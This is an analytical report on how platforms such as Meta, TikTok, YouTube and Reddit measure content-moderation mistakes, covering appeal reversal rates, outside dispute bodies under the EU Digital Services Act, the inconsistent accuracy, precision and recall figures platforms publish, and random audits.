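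These reasons affect users who broke the rules and users who didn't to different degrees. A missing notice keeps both groups from appealing, but the effort of appealing should be a stronger deterrent for users who expect to lose than for those who expect to win. A platform can test this by making appeals harder for only some users.

### An experiment with harder appeals

Atreja and colleagues ran such a test on r/pics, a Reddit community for sharing photographs with more than 29 million members. Volunteer moderators run each community and can ban people from it, but Reddit requires them to allow appeals of permanent bans. Sending an appeal takes almost no effort, but moderators told the researchers that they spend considerable time investigating each one, and some of the messages are abusive. In 2021 moderators across Reddit permanently banned more than 4.9 million users, so an appeal rate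 of 5% would produce roughly 250,000 appeals a year.

Researchers built AppealMod, a system that asks banned users to answer extra questions before a moderator sees their appeal. The questions cover what the user did and whether they understand the community's rules. For four months, the researchers randomly assigned people who appealed a ban to either this process or Reddit's usual one.

About 70% of the people who got the extra questions gave up before their appeals reached moderators. Moderators saw fewer than 10% of the appeals with abusive wording in that group. They still granted roughly as many appeals as in the group with the usual process.

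If 100 people in each group appeal and moderators let nine back in from each, the reversal rate is 9% under the usual process and 30% under AppealMod. The bans are equally good or bad in both groups because people were assigned at random. Treating the reversal rate as an error rate would therefore wrongly suggest that moderators were more than three times as likely to ban someone wrongly under AppealMod.

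The result is encouraging for platforms, since most of the people who gave up seem to have had weak cases. It is less clear how many people with strong cases gave up too. The extra questions gave moderators more information, which may have helped some users win who would otherwise have lost. Those wins could have offset the loss of deserving users who dropped out, leaving the number of successful appeals unchanged. The experiment also included only people who had already sent an appeal, so it can't show how many banned users never tried.

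A successful appeal on Reddit also means something different from one on Facebook. The moderators wanted to know whether a banned user had reflected on their behaviour and understood the rules. Many of the users they reinstated had presumably broken a rule and were sorry, so a successful appeal does not show whether the ban was a mistake.

### Copyright, where silence is hardest to read

Copyright removals usually start when a third party tells the platform that a post uses their work without permission. In the first half of 2025, YouTube received 742,000 legal notices from the EU under the Digital Services Act, and 422,000 of them concerned copyright. It acted on legal grounds 417,000 times in response to notices of all kinds.

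In some copyright disputes, Google describes itself as a neutral intermediary between the claimant and the uploader, who may end up in court. It records these cases as "decision omitted", a category that also includes withdrawn appeals and others that need no decision. Because these cases count neither as reversals nor as decisions that Google upheld, a wrongful copyright removal can be missing from the reversal rate even when the user complained.

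YouTube also runs Content ID, which compares every upload with recordings supplied by copyright owners and automatically makes a claim for the owner when it finds a match. Depending on the owner's settings, the claim can block the video, give the owner a share of its earnings or provide viewing statistics. An uploader who never expected to earn anything loses nothing from the last two and has little reason to dispute a false match, so a low dispute rate would be weak evidence that the matches are right.

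Facebook's figures allow a rough comparison between intellectual property removals of ordinary posts and of Marketplace listings. Users appealed 9.2% of the post removals, and the number of items Facebook restored was 21% of the number of appeals. Sellers appealed only 1.3% of the listing removals, and the reversal rate was 3%. Overall, Facebook reversed about one in 50 post removals and one in 2,500 listing removals.

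One explanation is that most of the sellers knew they were offering counterfeits, while people who posted a song or a film clip often believed they were allowed to. In that case, the Marketplace removals were mostly right. But a seller of a genuine second-hand handbag might also give up after one automated refusal and sell it somewhere else. Facebook removed 3.77 million listings for intellectual property reasons without receiving an appeal. Finding out how many were for genuine goods would require checking a random sample.

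## How reliable is the second review?

An appeal corrects a mistake only if the second review catches it. Companies disclose little about who or what carries out that review. Meta uses both people and software. For the first half of 2025, it reported a median of 0.9 hours to decide a complaint.

That speed doesn't prove that nobody looked at the appeals. Facebook received about six million appeals in the EU against removed posts and closed accounts in those six months, or about 33,000 a day. About 70 people working eight-hour shifts could review them at one minute each, and about 350 could at five minutes each. A minute may be enough for a photograph, but it is much less likely to be enough for a closed account, where the reviewer would have to find out what the owner did and whether somebody else had taken over the account.

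### People or software

Article 20 of the DSA only requires staff to supervise decisions on complaints. Meta has promised more for closed accounts, stating in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) that people still make the final decision on appeals against account closures. In the general announcement of its new AI systems, Meta (2026) said only that people would "play a key role" in them.

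Meta is handing more of its reviewing to software. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, citing the Financial Times, reports that large language models have already replaced half of all human review requests, and that Meta wants them to do 90% of tasks for some types of content by the end of 2026. It isn't clear how many of these requests were appeals. But Meta said in a statement quoted in ETCentric's *Meta Combines Facebook, Instagram Support into Single Hub* that appeals over disabled accounts now come with "AI assistance for eligible cases".

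Many users believe that no person has read their appeal. When Meta's Oversight Board invited comments on account closures, it received more than 750 that met its terms, and many commenters thought software had made the decisions, even on appeal (Oversight Board, *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures*, 2026). A woman in Toronto told CBC News that Meta closed her case within minutes of her appeal in September 2026 (SmarterArticles, *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal*, 2026). More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to let a human review appeals (Constantin, *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, 2026).

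After the New York Times investigated several account closures, Meta told the newspaper that its new AI tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations. It added that older tools had banned the five accounts the newspaper asked about. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* that Meta repeated the percentages to the Guardian in November 2026 and pointed out that users can appeal. The percentages compare how well software and people enforce the rules, not how well either handles an appeal, and the remark about older tools doesn't show who or what rejected the five appeals.

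None of this proves that Meta decides appeals without people. People who write to the Board about a lost account are a self-selected group, and a user cannot tell whether a hurried employee or a program made the decision. Meta staff confirm that help has become harder to get, and one told the Guardian that even people who know someone at Meta struggle to reach an employee who can deal with a difficult case. If software alone rejected an appeal in the EU, Meta would have broken Article 20, but the user in Toronto has no such protection.

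### Two ways to get an appeal wrong

A second review can uphold a wrongful removal, which lowers the reversal rate, or reverse a rightful one, which raises it. Users complain loudly when a wrongful removal is upheld, but hardly anyone complains when a post that broke the rules is restored, because the person who posted it has no reason to object.

A platform may reverse a rightful removal for reasons other than an error of judgement, such as goodwill, a journalist's enquiry or new evidence. Constantin describes a community organiser whose accounts Meta deleted over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had seized them. If the hackers posted such material, the software identified it correctly, and only evidence about who controlled the accounts could show that the owner was innocent.

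The rules may also change between the two decisions. Meta used to remove posts that applied the Arabic word "shaheed", loosely "martyr", to people it had designated as dangerous. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) says the word led to more removals than any other. Reviewers who followed that rule had to uphold these removals, even when the post was harmless. On the Board's advice, Meta ended the blanket ban, so an appeal that would have failed under the old rule might succeed under the new one, even if both reviewers applied the rules correctly. The earlier removals weren't wrongful by the platform's own standard, so reversal rates from that period couldn't have shown that the rule was bad.

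### Why a second look repeats the first mistake

Suppose users appeal 1,000 wrongful removals. In 600 of them the first decision was a slip, perhaps because the software ignored a caption or a tired moderator pressed the wrong button. In the other 400 the training material misdescribes the rule, so reviewers trained on it see a violation. If a new reviewer recognises 90% of the slips but only 10% of the errors that come from the training material, the appeals would restore 580 posts, 540 from the first group and 40 from the second.

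Meta restores a post only if two reviewers in a row disagree with the removal. With reviewers like these, that rule lowers the number of restored posts to 490, including 4 that were removed because of a misreading. Of the 510 posts that stay down, 396 were removed because of a misreading, and adding a third or fourth reviewer from the same team would not bring them back.

Meta's requirement for two reviewers protects the platform against unwarranted reversals. If one reviewer would mistakenly restore 10% of the posts that broke the rules, two in a row would restore only 1%, provided that their mistakes are unrelated. But the requirement also makes it harder for users with good cases to win their appeals.

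The history teacher's poster could belong to either group. If the software ignored her caption, a person who reads it will probably restore the photograph. But if the training material tells moderators to accept extremist posters only when the caption condemns the movement, every moderator will uphold the removal, because her caption just explains how the poster influenced people.

Software can repeat human reviewers' misreadings. Meta tests its new systems by comparing their decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, so a system that passes will tend to agree with those reviewers even where they are wrong. If the same model made the first decision and then reviewed the appeal using the same material, it would mostly reach the same decision.

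For *Ex Machina* (2017), Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon collected ten online workers' judgments on whether each of more than 100,000 Wikipedia discussion comments contained a personal attack. The workers' agreement was 0.45, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Professional moderators with a detailed rulebook should agree more often, but that may be because they all learned the same misreading of the rules.

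The Oversight Board describes this as a tension between prescription and discretion. Detailed instructions can make reviewers mechanical and cause them to miss important signs, while wide discretion can lead them to opposite conclusions from the same information. The Board's 2026 case about an Instagram account that threatened a journalist shows that even specialists at Meta can reach different conclusions. Employees passed the journalist's complaints to internal teams twice. The first time, Meta removed an insulting post. The second time, it identified two posts showing a bullseye over her face and closed the account.

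A reviewer may also defer to an earlier decision by a machine. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), in which volunteers did a simulated flying task, some with an automated aid that was usually right. Those with the aid missed events that it failed to point out. They also followed its wrong advice when other instruments, which they knew to be reliable, contradicted it. Moderation is a different job, and a reviewer on an appeal knows that someone objects to the decision. But the reviewer also knows that most appeals fail and that the system has already flagged the content as breaking a rule.

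In a 2025 case, the BBC understood that a human moderator had double-checked and confirmed an Instagram ban, according to an excerpt on Slashdot. Instagram later restored the account, apologised and told the user he had done nothing wrong. We can't infer from one case how often this happens, but it shows that a human check can fail to catch a wrongful ban.

### What outside bodies find

Independent reviewers should be better at finding misreadings that a platform's reviewers share, since they have different training and no earlier decision to defend. The European Commission reports that out-of-court dispute bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok that closed in the first half of 2025. Users can skip the platform's own appeal, so the figure includes an unknown number of decisions the platform had never reviewed a second time.

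It also matters whether the bodies could review the content. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* for April 2025 to March 2026 separates rulings on the content from default rulings, which the Centre makes in the user's favour when a platform sends it nothing to review.

| Appeals Centre Europe, April 2025 to March 2026 | Rulings | Against the platform |
|---|---|---|
| All rulings | 10,285 | 88% |
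| Default rulings, because the platform sent nothing | 7,378 | 100% |
| Rulings after reviewing the content | 2,907 | 59% |
| of which: removed posts | nearly 600 | 52% |
| of which: posts left up after a report | more than 2,100 | 63% |
| of which: suspended accounts | fewer than 150 | 35% |

Only the 52% and 35% figures are relevant to wrongful removals judged on their merits. The 52% happens to equal the Commission's figure for all the bodies but measures something else. The Centre's 59% mostly reflects complaints that a platform had left harmful posts up, and more than 1,000 of those complaints came from three organisations that campaign against hate speech or for media diversity.

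Default rulings can quickly change a review body's record. Appeals Centre Europe's first report, which runs to August 2025, lists 110 decisions for July and 818 for August, when the Centre began making default rulings. In that report, it overturned more than 90% of account suspensions, mostly by default. In the following year's figures, it overturned 35% of the suspensions it could examine.

Even the 35% is hard to interpret. The Centre asks for the last post that supposedly broke the rules, so its review may not cover everything that led to the suspension. It received that post from Meta in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes about Facebook and Instagram accounts. Sometimes the platforms said they couldn't find it, and sometimes they sent only the user's profile text. This is surprising, since Husovec concludes that platforms have to keep removed content until the appeal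 period ends. A default ruling doesn't show that a suspension was wrong, but it does mean the platform hasn't given outsiders what they need to check the decision.

The overturn rate also varies between rules. After reviewing the content, the Centre overturned 65 of 100 removals under rules on restricted goods, such as medicines and weapons, and 35 of 77 under rules on hate speech. Its earlier report describes a Facebook group that Meta suspended even though the company's rules allow people to discuss the medical merits of prescription drugs. The Centre found that this exception applied, and Facebook restored the group.

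User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, found more mistakes. Eder, Russo and colleagues, in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, report that it judged the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of the proceedings it concluded, and in 72.1% of those with a substantive legal review. Where it needed the restricted content from the platform, 66% of its rulings were based on missing information, and nearly all of those favoured the user. Two of the five authors work for User Rights and three for Tremau, a company that sells moderation software and advice, so they have an interest in the system's success.

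Before it rules on a case, User Rights passes the user's explanation to the platform and lets the platform reconsider. Platforms reversed their decisions at this stage in 35.8% of completed cases, but the rate was over half at one platform and about 2% at another. A platform that reverses its decision may have recognised a mistake after reading the explanation, or it may have decided that the case wasn't worth contesting.

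Platforms don't always follow an independent reviewer's recommendation. User Rights, one such reviewer, calculates that TikTok ends up treating the content as recommended in nearly 90% of cases, but Meta's platforms in only about 13%. Meta's own count of reversals therefore leaves out many removals that User Rights thought wrong.

### When Meta changes its own mind

When an outside body disagrees with a platform, the two may only be reading a rule differently. Appeals Centre Europe, for example, applies the platforms' policies with reference to human rights. The Oversight Board's cases provide evidence that doesn't depend on an outsider's reading, because Meta often reverses its own decision as soon as the Board raises a case.

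Gizmodo reports that Meta admitted error in 51 of the first 130 cases the Oversight Board shortlisted and in another 32 in 2022, when the Board overturned 9 of the 12 cases it went on to decide. The Board then began to publish these admissions as "summary decisions", which *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* defines as cases where Meta changes its mind after the Board selects a post for review. In 2023 the Board issued more than 50 decisions of all kinds and overturned Meta's original decision in about 90% of them, according to its *2023 Annual Report* (2024). In 2024, 31 of its 65 decisions were summary decisions.

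Users normally reach the Board only after Meta has dealt with their appeal, so in these cases Meta had usually had two chances to get the decision right. When the Board asked about the post, Meta applied its own rules again and reached the opposite conclusion. The most likely reason is that better-informed staff spent more time on it. If so, Meta can recognise many of these mistakes, but its ordinary second review doesn't catch them.

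### Why these rates are not the error rate of upheld decisions

The cases that reach an outside body are a selected sample, so they don't show that about half of the removals that platforms uphold are wrong. Users must have heard of the body, and Appeals Centre Europe complains that platforms hardly mention it. Users must also care enough to file another complaint. The body must then accept the complaint, and nearly half of the disputes the Centre received were ineligible. The Centre doesn't cover hacked accounts, impersonation or copyright, where wrongful removals may be common. Finally, the platform must send the content to the body.

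Each filter can raise or lower the reversal rate. People with strong cases may be the most persistent, which would raise it. A platform that sent only the cases it expected to win would lower it. The bodies also make mistakes, and nobody routinely rechecks their rulings. Platforms pay Appeals Centre Europe no matter who wins, so it has no direct financial reason to favour users, though it does depend on them to bring it cases.

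The cases reviewed are also very few compared with the decisions they are supposed to represent. In the first half of 2025, Facebook rejected roughly 1.5 million appeals against the removal of ordinary posts in the EU. In the year to March 2026, Appeals Centre Europe reviewed the content of 341 Facebook removals and overturned 187. The share of mistakes among those 1.5 million is still almost entirely unknown, as it is for removals that nobody appeals.

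The Oversight Board is even more selective. It received 558,235 appeals in 2024 and decided 65 cases. In Tribune Online's *Meta receives more than a million appeals over removed posts*, its representative Thomas Hughes said it looked for "emblematic" cases with "problematic elements", which helps to explain the 90%. The appeals themselves are also unrepresentative. A third came from the United States and Canada and only 7% from Central and South Asia, although India has more Facebook users than any other country.

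The outside reviews establish a minimum number of mistakes. Reviewers who saw the content found about 300 removals in a single year that they considered wrong, and Meta conceded dozens of others. Measuring how common such mistakes are among upheld decisions would require an independent review of a random sample of those decisions.

### When the reviewers went home in 2020

In March 2020, YouTube and Facebook sent most of their human reviewers home because of the coronavirus pandemic. Much of the work was too sensitive to do from home, so both companies relied more on software. YouTube warned that it would remove more videos that broke no rule and that appeals would take longer.

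| YouTube, 2020 | January to March | April to June |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated on appeal | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Reversal rate | 25% | 50% |
| Reversal share | 0.7% | 1.4% |

In August 2020 YouTube said it had accepted less accuracy on sensitive subjects such as violent extremism and child safety in order to remove as much harmful material as possible. It had also expected more appeals and assigned extra staff to them. The first decisions became worse, and this was visible because the second review kept up with the appeals.

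Facebook's figures moved in the opposite direction. It removed 22.5 million pieces of content for hate speech from April to June, up from 9.6 million in the previous quarter, yet it recorded far fewer appeals. The company said it had fewer reviewers and could not always offer an appeal. Users could still tell Facebook that they disagreed, and it reviewed some of those cases. The falls in appeals and successful appeals therefore did not show that users were more satisfied or that decisions had improved.

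YouTube's figures show how much the number of reinstatements depends on review capacity. Suppose it had not assigned the extra staff, and its reviewers had got through only 82,000 of the 325,000 appeals. Reversing half of those would have produced 41,000 reinstatements, the same number as in the previous quarter. The reported total would have looked unchanged, while 120,000 more users who deserved to win would still have been waiting.

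Changing the design of the notice can have a similar effect. Since early 2025, Meta has let people it finds to have broken certain rules for the first time choose between appealing and completing a short lesson to avoid the strike. The Oversight Board reports that nearly three million people started the lesson within three months. Some of them may have broken no rule and chosen the lesson because it was easier, and those wrongful removals would not appear in the appeal figures.

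Meta employees told the Guardian that layoffs had halved some moderation teams (*Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences*, 2026). If Meta's next reports show fewer reversals, possible explanations would include better first decisions and a shortage of reviewers.

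## How do platforms calculate the accuracy they publish?

Platforms in the EU also publish accuracy figures for their moderation software, and most are very high. TikTok reported 99.2% for the first half of 2025, and X reported 98.8% for the second half. Reversal rates can't show how often a removal is wrong, and these figures may not either, because some come from appeals and all depend on which posts the company counts.

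### What the law asks for

Article 15(1)(e) of the DSA requires platforms to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated tools. Article 42 requires very large platforms to break these indicators down by official EU language. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, point out that the law doesn't specify which dataset to measure accuracy on or which judgments count as correct (the ground truth).

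They also warn against taking "accuracy" literally, as the share of all decisions that were right, because most posts break no rule. On the hypothetical platform, 12,000 posts break the rules in a month and software removes 10,000 posts, 9,000 of them rightly. If users publish a million posts that month, the software makes 4,000 mistakes (1,000 wrongful removals and 3,000 missed posts) and is 99.6% accurate. Software that removed nothing would be 98.8% accurate.

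*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) requires platforms to report accuracy, precision and recall for moderation since July 2025, with separate rows for each type of moderation system. They must also describe the inputs and method behind the figures in at most 5,000 characters. But the regulation doesn't specify who decides whether a removal was correct, or which posts to include in the calculation.

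It also suggests other indicators that a platform can choose from, including the false positive rate and the false discovery rate. A platform could call either one its "error rate". On the hypothetical platform, the false positive rate is 0.1%, because the software removed 1,000 of the 988,000 posts that broke no rule. The false discovery rate is 10%, because 1,000 of the 10,000 removals were wrongful.

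The regulation's wording causes another difficulty, because it calls for accuracy, precision and recall "for automatically removed content". If a platform looks only at what its software removed, accuracy and precision are the same number, and recall is always 100% because the posts the software missed are not in the set. To calculate recall properly, the platform has to look for rule-breaking posts among those it left up.

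A platform can count every decision as correct unless it was reversed, run a random audit in which reviewers judge a sample of decisions afresh, or describe its quality checks in words. Imaginary platforms A and B each reversed 12,000 of their 1,000,000 removals. If they counted every other removal as correct, both would report 98.8% accuracy. But a random audit with careful reviewers would find that about 98% of A's removals and 80% of B's were correct. Both platforms could describe their quality checks in the same words.

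### TikTok from 2023 to 2026

TikTok's published accuracy has ranged from 91.8% to 99.2%, and TikTok has changed its definition of accuracy at least once. The 91.8% is for the second half of 2025, when TikTok also reported a precision of 97.6%. The table gives the precision for that period because it is closer to what TikTok previously called accuracy.

| Period | Figure | What TikTok counted |
|---|---|---|
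| September 2023 | about 94% | Appealed videos and ads that it did not reinstate |
| October to December 2023 | 98.6% | Videos and ads, removed or restricted, on which its decision stood |
| July to December 2024 | 99.1% | Not defined in the announcement |
| January to June 2025 | 99.2% | Not defined in the announcement |
| July to December 2025 | 97.6% (precision) | Automated decisions "later confirmed as accurate", according to a news report |

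In its first report under the DSA, TikTok (2023) gave its accuracy as 94%, based on the share of appealed videos and ads that it had not reinstated. Taken literally, this would mean that users lost 94% of their appeals and won 6%. That is hard to reconcile with the following quarter, when TikTok received 1,588,819 appeals from people and advertisers whose content it had acted against and reinstated 945,095 items, a reversal rate of roughly 59%. The appeals and reinstatements don't match exactly because some cases run over from one quarter to the next.

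TikTok probably divided the reinstatements by all automated removals, whether or not anyone had appealed. The figures for late 2023 allow a rough test of this, although they combine decisions by software and by people.

| 945,095 reinstatements divided by | Share reversed | Resulting "accuracy" |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals (1.59 million) | 59.5% | 40.5% |
| Removed videos and ads (13.0 million) | 7.3% | 92.7% |
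| Removed and restricted videos and ads (73.7 million) | 1.3% | 98.7% |

The second row is close to the 94% TikTok reported for September, and the third is close to the 98.6% it reported for the next quarter. TikTok said its second report covered a broader range of automated actions, including restrictions such as showing a video only to adults or keeping it out of the main recommendation feed. It imposed 60.7 million restrictions that quarter, almost five times the number of removals. Including them is enough to explain the rise from 94% to 98.6%, even if the software had not improved.

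TikTok reported an accuracy of 99.1% in *Our fourth transparency report on content moderation in Europe* (2025) and 99.2% in *Our fifth transparency report on content moderation in Europe* (2025). The fifth announcement describes the change as continued improvement in precision and consistency. The increase was less than a tenth of a percentage point (from 99.12% to 99.2%), and a small fall in the number of people who appeal would raise the figure by as much.

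TikTok's first report under the Commission's new template covers the second half of 2025. Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* says that TikTok removed about 112 million items, including comments, which it had not counted before, and that 97.6% of its automated decisions were "later confirmed as accurate". The word "confirmed" suggests that somebody checked the decisions, but the figure could also come from appeals. TikTok reported 15.4 million appeals for that half-year and reversed 46% of them, or about 7.1 million. That is 2.7% of the 258.7 million restrictions it reported making on its own initiative, which leaves 97.3% not reversed, close to the published figure. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that TikTok kept its old method, since a random audit would have produced nearly the same number only by coincidence.

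TikTok seems to have calculated its recall as the share of its removals made by automated systems. Trujillo and colleagues, who collected the accuracy figures of the eight largest social networks for that half-year, list TikTok's recall as 93.8%. Mobile Marketing Reads reports the same figure for the share of violating content that automated systems acted on without prior human review.

TikTok appears to calculate recall as the share of correctly removed posts that its software removed. This leaves out rule-breaking posts that nobody found, which recall normally includes. Suppose software correctly removes 938 posts, moderators correctly remove another 62, and 500 more posts that break the rules stay up. TikTok's apparent method gives a recall of 93.8%, but the software caught 938 of 1,500 rule-breaking posts, or 63%.

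Calculated this way, recall rises whenever people do less of the work, and it would reach 100% if a platform dismissed all its moderators. TikTok's automated share grew to 94.1% in the first half of 2026. By then, its moderation staff for the EU had shrunk to 3,738, from 6,354 in October 2024 (Drecksler, 2026, *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU*).

### Meta's overturn rate

Until the new template arrived, Meta used a different measure, the automation overturn rate. This is the percentage of content acted on by software that Meta later restored. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) gives a rate of 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram together in the first half of 2025. Meta calls the rate a "directionally approximate" indicator and acknowledges that "not all restores are errors and not all errors are restored".

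Meta counts a wrongful removal as accurate if nobody appeals it and Meta doesn't discover the error itself, or if Meta corrects it too late. Meta stopped counting restorations at the end of July 2025, one month after the period ended, so a post it removed on 30 June had to be restored within about a month to count as an error. EU law gives users at least six months to appeal. Meta says that only a small portion of the restorations may be missing.

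Meta also publishes the rate for ordinary Facebook posts in each of the EU's 24 official languages. The rates run from 5.9% for Slovenian to 24.7% for Maltese, with English at 10.7%, German at 18.5%, Spanish at 20.6% and Italian at 23.1%. Every language is above the 4.1% for the two platforms together, so the 4.1% must include a lot of material with a lower rate that isn't in the language table.

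That material includes Instagram and may include posts without recognisable language, such as bare links and photographs. It may also include accounts. Meta's definition refers to "content" in one place and "entities" in another, so it is unclear whether account closures count. If they do, they would dominate the result, because Facebook's software closed 105 million accounts in the EU in those six months and removed 19 million ordinary posts.

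Suppose software acts on 10 million items. Eight million are spam links and other items without a language, and the platform restores 1% of them, or 80,000. The other two million are posts in one of the 24 languages, and the platform restores 16.5% of them, or 330,000. The overall restoration rate is then 4.1%, about a quarter of the rate for posts in those languages.

Including spam, which users rarely contest, roughly halves such a rate in Facebook's own counts. Facebook restored 786,034 ordinary posts after an appeal, which is 4.1% of the posts that its software removed. Without spam, the share rises to 8.0%. Both percentages are approximate, because people, not software, had removed some of the restored posts, and Meta also restores posts that nobody appealed.

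Differences between languages are also hard to interpret because they may reflect how often people appeal and how readily reviewers restore posts, as well as how well the software works. Maltese has few speakers, so a small number of mistakes could change the rate considerably.

Comparing languages across companies is even riskier. In late 2023, TikTok reported an error rate of 2.4% for Germany, while Meta's overturn rate for German in early 2025 was 18.5%. This almost eightfold difference doesn't reliably show how often each company's software made mistakes in German, because TikTok counted millions of mild restrictions and reported by country rather than by language.

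Meta has better evidence of accuracy than the overturn rate. Before fully launching a new tool, it runs the tool without letting it act on anything, and human reviewers check what it would have done. Meta also says it regularly audits random samples of decisions by its software and its reviewers. The accuracy section of its Facebook report describes these checks but doesn't include their results.

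### Eight networks on the same form

The first reports under the common template should have ended such confusion, since every platform had to fill in the same three fields. The figures below for the second half of 2025 come from Trujillo and colleagues' compilation. The last column, which is not in the reports, gives the share of items in each company's calculation that must have broken the rules for its three figures to be consistent.

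| Service | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of rule-breaking items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | about 1% or less |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | under 2% |
| YouTube, without advertising | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | about 1% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | about 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | about 74% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | about 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | about 96% |
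| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | no share fits |

The implied share follows from the definitions. Let A be accuracy, P precision and R recall, and let b be the share of items in the calculation that broke the rules. The software rightly removes bR of all items. It wrongly removes bR(1−P)/P and misses b(1−R). These two kinds of error must add up to 1−A, so

b = (1−A) / [(1−R) + R(1−P)/P]

For Pinterest, this is 0.08 divided by 0.109, or about 73%. The results are approximate because some companies rounded their figures. The calculation also assumes that each company used the same items for all three measures.

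The companies evidently measured different things. Facebook, Instagram and YouTube seem to have counted roughly everything people post, of which a small share breaks the rules. About three quarters of the items that Pinterest and X counted broke the rules, which can't be true of everything on those services, so they probably counted only items that their software had flagged or a reviewer had looked at. TikTok's calculation included almost no posts that its software had rightly left alone, which fits the guess that TikTok started from its own removals.

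Which items a company counts can therefore make a good system look bad, or a bad one look good. TikTok's accuracy is lower than Facebook's only because Facebook's figure includes an enormous number of harmless posts that nobody would have removed, counted as correct decisions. TikTok's recall is 93.8% and Facebook's is 52%, but the two companies seem to calculate it differently. Software made 81% of Facebook's removals of ordinary posts in the first half of 2025, so TikTok's apparent method would have given Facebook a recall of about 81%. Facebook seems to have also counted at least some rule-breaking posts that its systems missed.

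YouTube's software has an accuracy of 98.9% but a recall of 0.15%, which is the share of rule-breaking items it caught. Out of a million items, roughly 10,800 broke the rules, and the software caught 16 of them. If it had caught none, its accuracy would still have been 98.9%, which is the problem that Wei and colleagues warned about.

But the recall figure can hardly describe YouTube as a whole. YouTube reported about 30 million restrictions outside advertising for that half-year. If those were 0.15% of all rule-breaking items, there would have been about 20 billion such items, or more than 40 for each monthly user in the EU. YouTube probably measured something narrower or defined recall in its own way. It also gave ranges rather than single values in this part of its report, so these calculations are rough.

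Snapchat's figures for precision, recall and accuracy are inconsistent. If 94% of its removals were right and it caught 95% of the rule-breaking items, its accuracy must have been at least about 89%, even if the calculation included no harmless posts that were correctly left up. Snapchat reported 84%. The company may have calculated accuracy from one set of decisions, and precision and recall from another.

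Meta now reports precision of 96% for Facebook and 97% for Instagram, close to the 95.9% obtained by subtracting its old overturn rate of 4.1% from 100%. Meta may be reporting its old measure as precision, though a random audit could have produced similar numbers.

The breakdown by language didn't work well either. Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 languages, and X covered seven. TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube reported by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. Trujillo and colleagues say in one place that LinkedIn covered 22 languages and in another that it reported by country. Snapchat explained that it used country as a substitute because it doesn't generally track the language of posts. A country figure can hide poor accuracy in a less common language. If software often misjudges Hungarian posts in Romania, for example, Romania's rate will mostly reflect how well the software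 handles Romanian.

### Whether the counts behind the figures agree

Every accuracy figure based on appeals divides reversals by a count of automated decisions, so an unreliable count makes the figure unreliable. Two groups of researchers have compared the counts that platforms give in different places.

*From Reports to Reality* (Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn, 2025) examines Instagram using its first four transparency reports, the EU's public database of statements of reasons, Meta's assessment of the risks Instagram poses, and an independent audit by Ernst & Young. It checks whether the numbers within a report add up, whether different sources agree about the same period, and whether one report can be compared with the next.

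Instagram did poorly on all of these tests. In the first report, it listed 76.3 million removals, but the named categories added up to 71.4 million fewer. This may not be an arithmetical mistake, because the total includes "other violations", but Instagram gave no specific reason for 94% of its removals. In the second report, it recorded 15.4 million account closures, while the database had 9 million for the same period. In the fourth, the figures were 18.5 million and 23.7 million. According to Sekwenz and colleagues, the auditors found that Instagram had no fully standardised process for reconciling the two sources.

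Instagram reported 75.1 million automated removals in its first report, then 35.7 million, 10.5 million and 5.8 million, without explaining the fall. Part of it seems to come from changes in the categories, since spam made up most of the removals in the second report and wasn't a category in the first. If Instagram had restored the same number of automatically removed posts in each period, say 500,000, its overturn rate would have risen from 0.7% to 8.6% because there were fewer removals.

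Sekwenz and colleagues also compared Instagram's 8.4% overturn rate with TikTok's 98.6% accuracy and 1.4% error rate. They conclude that such comparisons are unreliable without standard definitions. A researcher at HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, came to a similar view of the early reports because each platform had interpreted the rules in its own way and the reports often listed figures for removals, complaints and automatic deletions without showing how they were related.

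Trujillo and colleagues compared the eight networks' first reports under the common template with 630 million database entries. They also scored each source from 1 to 5 for qualities such as completeness and consistency. X's report got 4.67, the joint highest score, and its database entries got 1, the lowest. The researchers suspect that separate teams at X prepare the two. The scores measure how well companies followed the reporting instructions, so X's high score is not evidence that its software is 98.8% accurate.

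An accuracy figure for automated tools depends on knowing which decisions were automated, and the networks also give inconsistent accounts of that. Facebook and Instagram reported that software alone made a large share of their decisions, yet they marked none of their database entries as fully automated. X marked nearly all of its entries as involving no automation, though it decided most of them on the day the user posted the content. The researchers consider it implausible that X decided so quickly without automation. Pinterest, YouTube and LinkedIn reported far more automation in their transparency reports than in the database.

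Outsiders can't use the database to recalculate a company's accuracy. The entries often don't reliably show which decisions the software made, and they don't include the posts, so outsiders can't sample the removals and judge whether they were right.

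## What do random samples find that appeals miss?

A random audit of removals includes those that nobody contests, which appeal figures leave out. In its first worldwide estimate of this kind, published in December 2025, Meta reported that about one in ten of the posts it had removed from Facebook and Instagram broke no rule.

### How a random audit works

Suppose Platform A wants to know how many of its 1,000,000 removals were wrongful. It decides which removals the audit covers, such as all those from one month, and has a computer pick 1,000 of them at random, so that every removal has a known chance of selection. If the platform drew only from its appeals queue, or skipped posts whose owners had since closed their accounts, the sample would not represent all the removals. The platform must also have kept each post as it looked when it was removed, because reviewers can't judge the history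 teacher's poster without its caption.

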